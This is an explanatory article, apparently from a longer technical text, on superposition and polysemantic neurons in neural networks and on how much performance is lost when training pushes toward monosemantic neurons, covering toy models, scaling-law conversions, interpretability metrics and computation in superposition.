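# The performance cost of suppressing superposition in neural networks

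## What is superposition, and how is the cost of suppressing it counted?

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions, with the features sharing neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations, proposed superposition to explain why many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

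Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. A network of monosemantic neurons would be much easier to analyze, since one could label each neuron and trace how the labelled neurons affect one another. Several groups have tried to train such networks and have measured how much performance they lose. This loss, or the extra size or compute needed to recover it, is called the interpretability tax.

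### Neurons and the nonlinearity

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The coordinates of the nonlinear function's output are called neurons.

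Single neurons are a sensible place to look for meaning because of the nonlinearity. Between two purely linear operations, one can rotate the vectors and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no coordinate is special. With a ReLU in between, the result depends on the choice of axes. Applied to the point (1, −1), a ReLU gives (1, 0). If one first rotates the point by 45°, it lands on (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that such a layer has a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The residual stream, the running sum to which every attention and MLP block adds its output, has no privileged basis, so it may not make sense to ask what one of its coordinates means.

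### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a two-dimensional example to distinguish "polysemantic" from "in superposition", terms people often treat as synonyms.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, French text and text about music. French raises only neuron 1 and music raises only neuron 2, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45° makes French raise each neuron by 0.71, and makes music lower neuron 1 by 0.71 and raise neuron 2 by 0.71. (These are changes from each neuron's resting level, since the output of a ReLU cannot be negative.) Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The two features still fit in the layer's two dimensions without interfering, because their directions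 are still perpendicular. Adding 0.71 times neuron 1 to 0.71 times neuron 2 measures how French the text is, because music's contributions to that sum cancel exactly.

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. Representing more features than there are perpendicular directions is called superposition, and no rotation can remove it. The best arrangement for three features spaces their directions 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along the first feature's direction gives −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. Applying a ReLU to the reading sets the −0.5 to 0, so any one of the three features can be recovered perfectly when it is active alone. But when all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no method of reading can distinguish the result from an empty input.

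Shi and colleagues use a formal test based only on the features' directions and what can be decoded from them. A set of features is in superposition if every feature overlaps at least one other and a single decoder can still recover them all to within a chosen tolerance. When there is more than one recoverable feature per dimension, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. The rotated pair is not in superposition, however muddled its neurons look, because its two features do not overlap.

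If a network's neurons are polysemantic only because its features aren't aligned with them, an equally good network with monosemantic neurons may well exist, and training only has to find it. But if the features outnumber the layer's dimensions, removing superposition requires dropping some features or widening the layer.

Rotation is one of several ways that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, lists two others, which are features that the network represents nonlinearly and memorisation schemes that involve no meaningful features. It also describes a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. The natural solution uses x + y and x − y, so anyone who tests the neurons against x and y separately will find that they respond to both. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one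 neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation is that the usual training loss for language models is often lower when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one of them cleanly.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the polysemanticity in large language models comes from superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call superposition in these models a hypothesis, and point out that methods for extracting interpretable features from a model's activations can succeed even without superposition. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found some direct evidence for it in three neurons in one early layer of a language model, which each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases.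 None of the three identifies the phrase reliably alone, but the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else the team compared it with.

### Ways to push training toward monosemantic neurons

Researchers can discourage neurons from sharing features in several ways. They can use an activation function in which large activations suppress small ones, such as the softmax linear unit. They can add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the neurons' activity, or limit that activity directly with a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They can also widen the layer so that there are fewer features per neuron. A mixture of experts uses a router to send each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so that each sub-network handles a narrower range of inputs. Finally, researchers can force most of the weights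 to zero so that each neuron has only a few connections.

None of these guarantees monosemantic neurons, as the experiment with one active neuron shows. Each changes how likely such neurons are, and the resulting loss in performance depends on how it is measured.

### The units of cost

The most basic measure is the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a loss of about 3 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 20 in this example, and is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, but perplexity makes gaps look larger. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats,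 a 1% rise in loss is a rise of about 2.5% in perplexity.

Downstream accuracy, the share of benchmark questions a model gets right, is closer than loss to what users care about. It is also noisier and may not reflect small differences in loss. It serves here mostly as a safeguard, because an average loss over a large body of text can hide a weakness in one skill.

A loss difference of 0.05 nats means little to most readers, so some papers convert it into effective model size, the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss as the modified one. For *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary transformers with about 10 million to 50 billion parameters and used the resulting curve of loss against size to make this conversion. In their hypothetical example, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.3 and one with 2 billion reaches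 2.1, so a modified model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 performs like an ordinary model twice its size.

The conversion needs a formula for the curve, and the following calculation is an illustration with a published one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of transformers trained close to convergence on plenty of text follows

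L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings that encode tokens and positions, and N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Suppose now that a modified model with N parameters performs like an ordinary model with rN parameters. The constant cancels, and its loss is r^−0.076 times that of an ordinary model of its own size. The softmax linear unit on its own made models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller, so r lies between 0.7 and 0.5 and the loss is about 2.7 to 5.4% higher. For an ordinary model at 2.5 nats the figures come out as follows.

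| Performs like a model that is | Loss rises by | Extra nats | Perplexity goes from 12.2 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% smaller | 0.4% | 0.01 | 12.3 |
| 30% smaller | 2.7% | 0.07 | 13.0 |
| 50% smaller | 5.4% | 0.14 | 13.9 |

The first row works as a check because Elhage and colleagues equate a 5% change in size with roughly 0.01 nats on their own curves.

Because the exponent is so small, a loss just 1% higher corresponds to a model about 12% smaller. A large size penalty can therefore reflect a gap in loss that a different random seed or a better learning rate might have closed. Tuning one of the two models more carefully than the other can also accidentally create or hide a penalty.

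The formula is also a local fit. Kaplan and colleagues derived it from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with an explicit floor, a loss that no amount of scale removes, and treats it as an empirical model of a limited range. With a floor, only the loss above it depends on model size, which is one reason a constant gap in nats can mean a growing penalty in parameters. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that the fitted numbers may also change with the architecture and the range of sizes. The percentages in the table therefore give only a rough sense of proportion, and a careful experimenter would estimate effective sizes from baselines trained for the experiment.

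### What the comparison holds fixed

"Performs like a smaller model" is ambiguous, because "smaller" can refer to the total number of parameters or to the number used on each token. The distinction hardly matters for a dense model, meaning an ordinary network with no constraint on how many neurons are active, because every parameter takes part in processing every token. Kaplan and colleagues estimate training compute at about 6N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so two dense models with equal N need about the same compute to train on the same text. In sparse designs, the two counts differ. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and it will look far better compared with a much smaller dense model that has as many active parameters than with a dense model that has as many parameters in total.

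In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made the models easier to interpret but increased their loss. Enlarging the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and loss. Sparsity therefore worsens performance when models are compared at the same total number of weights, but improves it when they are compared at the same number of nonzero weights. It compares least favorably on training compute, because the team computed gradients for all the weights, including the zeros. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and deploy.

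Widening the network raises the same difficulty. In the standard transformer shape that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters, so doubling the number of neurons in every MLP layer makes the model about 1.67 times as large. Suppose a team does this, gets monosemantic neurons, and matches the original model's loss. By the same power law, an ordinary model of the new size should have a loss nearly 4% lower, so a comparison with the original model misses the performance the team gave up.

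The same increase in loss also gives a different percentage when it is converted to compute instead of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for training compute, assuming optimal allocation, with an exponent of only 0.050. Under that law, a 2.7% higher loss, which corresponds to a model 30% smaller, corresponds to about 42% less training compute. A 5.4% higher loss, which corresponds to half the parameters, corresponds to about 65% less compute. All of these figures are correct, but percentages from different papers may measure different quantities.

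Some experiments avoid the problem by comparing models with similar loss. Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss and, for each of 20 simple coding tasks, pruned each model to the smallest set of connections that could still do the task. The sparse model needed about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense one. Such comparisons measure the gain in interpretability at equal performance, but not the extra resources needed to build the sparse model.

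### How researchers score monosemanticity

A price means little without some measure of what it buys, and here the methods are weaker than on the side of performance.

The oldest method is for people to inspect the text that makes a neuron fire. In the softmax linear unit experiments, an evaluator spent one or two minutes on around 20 snippets of text on which a neuron fired strongly, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The evaluators had written the paper themselves, but they did not know which model a neuron came from. One of them had a stricter standard than the other two, so the percentages of neurons marked interpretable may not be comparable between papers.

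Because human inspection is slow, researchers have used language models for much of it since 2023. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A model then predicted, from the explanation alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that it represents one concept that is hard to put into words, or that GPT-4 explained it badly, since at the time it still wrote worse explanations than people did.

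Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that need less compute and also check the explanation against text that does not activate the unit. In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict which passages will activate the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. An explanation that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so using both tests reveals more than using either alone.

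Sparse probing works in the other direction, from a feature to its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues start with labelled text, such as passages marked as French or not French, and train a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. They score it by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the classifier fires) with recall (how often the classifier fires when the feature is present). If k = 1 gives a high F1, one neuron tracks the feature closely. If the classifier does badly with one neuron and well with three, the cause may be superposition, or the feature may be a compound of simpler ones. A network could represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one for each part of the description.

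Probing finds only the features that someone thought to label, and a neuron with a high F1 for one feature may also respond to others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles explained less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that the test had barely sampled them.

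Superposition can be measured without guesswork only in toy models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data from features they chose, so they could read each feature's direction directly from the weights. For each feature, they projected all the other feature directions onto its own, squared the results and added them up. The sum is 0 for a feature that has a dimension to itself and for each feature in the rotated pair described earlier. It is 0.5 for each of the three directions at 120°. This sum measures superposition itself, while the other methods measure only its possible symptoms in the neurons. However, it requires knowing the features in advance, and nobody knows them for a real language model.

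Much of the evidence rests on the text that activates a neuron most strongly, so that text deserves particular suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron responded mainly to a narrow set of German words.

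Testing a unit across its whole range of activation is better than looking only at the examples that activate it most. Bricken and colleagues did this for a unit that responds to Arabic script. They had extracted it from a model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. That share was 98% where the unit was strongly active but only 25% where it was barely active, so the top examples alone would have made the unit look like a nearly perfect detector.

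The bias becomes more serious when researchers choose an architecture by this score. Elhage and colleagues later wrote in a note added to the softmax linear unit paper that they had become more pessimistic about their metric. A neuron that has one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly, and they expect strong activations to be the least reliable guide to the whole neuron when training favours giving those activations a single meaning. A change that only moved a neuron's other features into its weak activations would raise the score, but the network could still use those features, so the loss might barely increase.

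## Why should giving up superposition cost anything?

A network trained on varied text can probably use far more features than its layers have dimensions. Text mentions an enormous number of people, places, phrases and topics, and recognizing almost any of them helps predict some next word. A layer of a language model typically has only hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Without superposition, the layer has to leave out most of these features, and the network predicts a little worse whenever a missing feature would have helped.

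Most of these features are also rare. Very few passages mention a given town, so a dimension reserved for that town would go unused nearly all the time. On this argument, superposition is a form of compression in which features share a dimension, and the overlap does harm mainly when two of them are present together. Suppose two features share a dimension and each is present in 1% of passages, independently of the other. Storing the second feature then helps in one passage in 100 and does harm in one in 10,000.

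The overlaps can also be slight, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, m. But some interference always remains when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of squared overlaps described above. For n features with directions of length 1, the sum averages at least (n − m)/m, however the directions are arranged. The sum is 0.5 for each of three directions at 120°, and it averages at least 9 when there are ten times as many features as dimensions. The network can tolerate that much overlap only if most of the overlapping features are absent at any given moment and whatever reads the layer can filter out interference from the rest.

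### A toy model with known features

Elhage and colleagues tested this argument on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the bias b to make x′ match x. The loss is the squared error on each feature times that feature's importance I, summed over the features:

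L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Each column of W is the direction in which the model stores one feature, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between these directions.

Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. The best linear model gives perpendicular directions to the m most important features and ignores the others, because a feature that is present produces a false reading on every feature it overlaps, including absent ones. The ReLU helps by removing negative false readings, as it did for the three directions at 120°. A slightly negative bias removes small positive ones as well, but also shrinks the true values a little.

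In one experiment, a model compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the model stored the five most important and dropped the rest, as a linear model would. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in pairs of exactly opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. A larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions stored about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity.

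Without superposition, a model with five dimensions can store at most five of the 20 features. The 15 least important features carry only about 17% of the total importance, so a model that stored the top five perfectly would leave about 17% of the weighted variance unexplained. If all 20 features were equally important, it would leave 75% unexplained. The loss therefore depends heavily on how important the dropped features are, and dropping many of them need not cause a large loss.

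Elhage and colleagues trained many models with two features and one dimension to see when the features begin to share the dimension. They varied how often the features were present, from always to 1% of the time, and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the model ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions. The third arrangement is superposition, which occurs when features are rare. The boundaries between the regions are sharp. The team also derived a formula for each arrangement's loss and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

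### Two features in one dimension

The following calculation for the smallest case is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose two equally important features are each present independently with probability p, and each takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when present.

Suppose first that the dimension belongs to feature 1. The model reproduces that feature perfectly. Its best output for feature 2 is the average value, p/2, which the bias provides. The expected squared error is then the variance of feature 2, p/3 − p²/4.

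If the network stores the two features in opposite directions, the single stored number is x₁ − x₂. The readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for feature 1 and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for feature 2. If at most one feature is present, both readings are exact. If both are present, say at 0.8 and 0.3, the stored number is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

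| Probability that a feature is present | Loss with a dedicated dimension | Loss with opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

Giving up superposition makes the loss about nine times as large at p = 0.1 and about 100 times as large at p = 0.01. Above p = 4/7, superposition gives the higher loss, so forbidding it would not increase the loss.

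This threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is I times as important as the first, with I < 1, the same algebra gives a crossover at p = 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature a tenth as important, the crossover is at p = 0.16. A less important feature must be rarer to be worth storing, because it also interferes with the more important one.

The exact thresholds are only a rough guide, because the calculation compares just two fixed designs and training may find another. Tom McGrath describes one in a comment published with the toy model and cited by Shi and colleagues. When both features are common and important, the best weights can point them in the same direction, so that the model stores a blend of the two. The threshold also depends on the kind of feature. For features that are either on or off, Shi and colleagues get a crossover at p = 1/2, assuming a dropped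 feature is decoded as zero. In a different toy model, by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. An on/off feature's kurtosis exceeds 3 when the feature is present less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%.

### How the layer is read

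The filtering in this example happens in the readout, and most of the benefit disappears if the readout is linear. In the on/off version, Shi and colleagues measure success by the share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains. The ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare the features are. The stored number is the difference between two features with equal variance, and a linear decoder cannot tell a low value of one from a high value of the other.

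Linear probes can be misleading when used to measure superposition. If a probe recovers half of a feature's variance, the feature may seem badly stored even though the network's next nonlinear layer can recover it almost perfectly.

More elaborate decoders can recover more features at once from the same space. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to read every combination of k present features correctly. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. But that search takes many steps, and the next layer of a network can read features only with a matrix and a nonlinearity.

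Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyzed a readout of this simpler kind, the same ReLU decoder as in the toy model, and required only that it identify which on/off features are present. If the directions are suitably spread and features occur at random, it succeeds with high probability when up to on the order of m/log n features are present at once, where m is the number of dimensions and n the number of features. If it must succeed on every possible combination, their guarantee covers only about √m features at once. Quadrupling the width almost quadruples the typical capacity but only doubles the guaranteed capacity. A network that does well on average can therefore still fail on unusual combinations, and those failures would barely change its average loss.

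Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, bounded the loss itself. Their model resembles the toy model but has no bias, takes positive and negative inputs, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power t^q, such as the cube. They measured how much the autoencoder can reduce its squared error compared with always outputting zero. Without superposition, the best reduction is proportional to pm, where p is the probability that a feature is present and m is the number of dimensions. A linear activation does no better, even with overlapping directions. With superposition and very rare features, the best reduction is proportional to p·m^q. For a cubic activation and ten dimensions, this is 100 times as large, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify. This gain requires each feature to be present in fewer than about one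 in 1,000 inputs.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also proved an upper limit for more common features. If the feature values are roughly normally distributed, the reduction cannot exceed a constant times m. Dividing by the result without superposition shows that the advantage of sharing cannot grow faster than 1/p. For features that are present half the time, sharing can therefore improve the reduction by at most a constant factor, however many features there are. They doubt that ordinary training would find the intricate arrangement they used to prove how much sharing can achieve. Their bounds describe what is possible for one family of activations, which does not include the ReLU.

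### Superposition as lossy compression

None of these formulas applies directly to a trained language model, because nobody has a list of its features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate the amount of superposition without one. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and add up how strongly each of its units fires over many inputs. Dividing by the total turns these sums into shares p_i. The number of effective features is then

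F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

F is e raised to the entropy of the shares, the same formula as perplexity. Four units with equal shares give F = 4. If one unit has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6, because rarely used units count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition, ψ. A value of 1 means every effective feature could have its own neuron. Bereska and colleagues interpret any higher value as lossy compression, in which the layer carries more than it could without interference.

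Across 100 toy models with 20 features and five dimensions, the measure correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the known weights. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, the MLP blocks had the most effective features, and the count peaked in an early block. The paper gives that peak as 5,600 in the text but as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a graph caption. A factor of 20 implies about 500 neurons, which fits the block's 512 output dimensions. If "neurons" instead means the activations after the nonlinearity, the block has 2,048, and the two figures come to about three and five effective features per neuron.

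Experiments on simple algorithms test the compression argument. Bereska and colleagues trained small transformers to reverse or sort a short sequence and compressed their activations into progressively fewer dimensions. The networks needed about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. Once the number of dimensions fell to that level, further compression damaged performance and did not push ψ above 1. The team thinks this is probably because these tasks use the same features on almost every input, so the features are not rare enough for superposition to help. A network for such a task would therefore lose little if superposition were suppressed.

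Pressure on capacity had less predictable effects. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half, perhaps because each feature needed several neurons as a backup. Training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) up to doubled the number on two-class tasks, where the networks had spare capacity, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

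The measure has the same weaknesses as the sparse autoencoder it relies on. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept growing with the size of the autoencoder, because larger autoencoders split features into finer pieces. The formula also does not use the angles between directions, so a ψ above 1 indicates superposition only if the autoencoder's units correspond to features that the network represents. Bereska and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing networks measured in the same way and caution against reading it as a literal count. The measure also doesn't show how much the network's loss would rise if F had to fit within N.

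### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model is about storing features. Its compressed layer has no nonlinearity, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. MLP neurons have to compute new features from old ones, such as "this is Python code and the last line opened a bracket". A network could in principle store features in superposition between the MLPs and still compute each new one with its own neuron. How much performance a network loses by having monosemantic neurons therefore depends on how much it gains from computing in superposition.

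In an early example from Elhage and colleagues, a network with fewer neurons than features learned to output the absolute value of each feature. When one neuron excited an unrelated output, another neuron suppressed that output, and the final ReLU removed what was left.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits on how much a network can compute in superposition, which Shi and colleagues restate. Storing K on/off features, with only a fixed number present at once, takes a number of dimensions proportional to log K. Computing K new features takes far more dimensions. Their main example is a list of K logical ANDs, each of which is on when two particular inputs are both on. If one architecture can output these ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters, then the parameters must specify one of K! orders, which takes on the order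 of K log K bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers of m × m weights, with a fixed number of bits per weight, m must be at least on the order of √(K log K).

Ignoring unknown constants, a million ANDs need about 20 dimensions to store and at least about 4,500 neurons to compute. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes K ANDs with about √K log K neurons, or 20,000 in this example, if at most two inputs are on at once. Giving each AND its own neuron would take a million neurons, so superposition could in principle reduce the number of neurons by a factor of 50 or more.

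In this example, superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the number of nonzero weights. A neuron dedicated to one AND needs only two incoming weights, so the million-neuron network has a few million nonzero weights. The narrow network also has millions, since its layers contain at least 4,500 × 4,500 weights. Whether monosemantic neurons need more computation therefore depends on whether the hardware has to process all the zeros, the same difficulty that Gao and colleagues met with their weight-sparse transformers.

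The lower bound applies only to an architecture that must be able to produce every ordering, and a single fixed function may need much less. The constructions can be efficient only for enormous networks. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how one layer can compute all the pairwise ANDs of n inputs with a number of neurons that grows only as the eighth power of log n. For a million inputs, that eighth power is about 25 billion, as Shi and colleagues point out.

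### Does compressed computation use superposition?

Training may not produce a network that computes in superposition, even though such networks are possible. Much of the discussion has centred on a toy model introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025). The model is trained to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs, using only 50 ReLU neurons. An obvious solution without superposition assigns one input to each neuron and ignores the other 50 inputs. The trained network reached a lower loss than this solution, apparently because it was computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

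Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network first embeds the inputs in a larger space along random directions that are not quite perpendicular, and a residual connection carries the slightly mixed inputs straight to the output. They showed that this is mathematically the same as training a plain one-layer network on the target

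y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets of the others. The network could lower its loss by fitting the mixture, without computing any additional ReLUs.

Their experiments support this. When they set M to zero, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term fell back to the simple solution's loss as soon as they continued training it on clean targets, so the mixing had done more than help training find a better solution. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. Weights derived from M alone also beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network, so part of the trained network's mechanism remains unexplained.

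In the most recent paper, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing term. (Heimersheim is also an author of both earlier papers.) When they trained the network on squared error, it again learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes much more. One error of size 1 and four errors of size 0.5 have the same total squared error, but the four small errors add up to only a quarter of the fourth-power loss. A network can therefore reach a lower loss by computing all 100 functions slightly wrong than by learning half and ignoring the rest.

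The trained network did this. The simple solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Each input activated five to seven neurons, each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, and the output weights identified an input by its combination of neurons. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons belonging to another, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three numbers, with a loss only 13% higher than the original's. These results are good evidence that the small network computes in superposition, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the result the same way.

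The two findings are compatible, and together they complicate the compression argument. With the same inputs, task and number of neurons, the network learned superposition when trained on the fourth power of the error but not when trained on squared error. A ban on superposition would therefore have changed nothing for the network trained on squared error, but would have made the other perform much worse. The storage model, however, readily uses superposition even under squared error. Language models are trained on neither loss but on the negative logarithm of a probability, and the experiments do not show which of the two this more closely resembles in its effect on superposition.

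### What the toy models leave out

In these models, the experimenter sets how many features there are, how often each occurs, how much it matters and whether it occurs independently of the others. Together these properties determine how much performance is lost, and nobody knows any of them with confidence for a language model. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear what carries over to real networks. A scaling law derived from superposition fits some language models, but that analysis covers only the output layer and uses tokens as the features.

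The models also treat overlap as purely harmful, except that it saves space. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of overlap from overlap that reflects a relation between features. For example, a network may place the days of the week around a circle in a shared plane because their order is useful. Forcing these features apart might reduce performance even if the network has enough dimensions to separate them. But separating features that share neurons in a layer with plenty of room need not reduce performance.

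It is also hard to tell whether a language model benefits from the computations found in it. Hänni and colleagues showed that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read from the activations of suitable random networks, even though these networks were never trained to use it. A probe that finds such a feature in a trained model may therefore have found something that the later layers ignore, in which case removing it would not hurt performance.

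The toy models also keep the width fixed, so a feature that does not fit is lost. A language model has many layers, and if one of them drops a feature, another may be able to recompute it from the surrounding text. Its designers can also widen the layers to avoid losing features, but the theory gives no estimate of how many neurons that would take.

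## Can small networks have single-meaning neurons without losing accuracy?

Small networks can have single-meaning (monosemantic) neurons without losing accuracy on simple artificial tasks, if the layer has somewhat more neurons than there are features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks that reached the same loss whether their neurons were mostly monosemantic or mostly polysemantic. They got the mostly monosemantic networks by changing only the initialization or the learning rate.

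Each example draws on 512 features. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, so about eight are present at a time, and each one present has a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 strengths to 64 numbers, which are the network's input. The features are in superposition in this input whatever the network learns, much as they may be in a transformer's residual stream. The network multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds a bias for each neuron, applies a ReLU and multiplies by a second matrix. Training determines only whether each neuron responds to one feature or many.

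The team used three tasks, all with squared error as the loss. The feature decoder must recover the 512 original strengths. The re-projector must output a second random compression of those strengths, again to 64 numbers. In the third task, features can be positive or negative, and the network must output the absolute value of each.

To score a neuron, the team presented each feature alone at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation h, counting negative activations as zero in the sum:

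r = (largest h) / (sum of h over all features)

A neuron with an activation of 0.9 for one feature and 0.1 for another has r = 0.9. The team counted a neuron as monosemantic only if r was above 0.999, so the other features together could contribute at most about a thousandth of the total. Because the test presents features one at a time, it cannot detect a neuron that also fires for some combination of other features.

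### Two solutions with the same loss

With 1,024 neurons, decoders trained at different learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights) reached practically the same loss. At low learning rates, many of their neurons fired for a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. The team generated new data for every batch, so the losses also measure performance on new examples.

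Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron's weights point exactly along one feature's direction, and all directions have length 1. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, positively or negatively. With a bias of zero, the neuron would respond to about half of the other 511 features when each is presented alone. These responses are small, but there are so many that r would be only about 0.04. With the same weights and a bias of −0.4, most such neurons would respond to no other feature, which raises r to 1.

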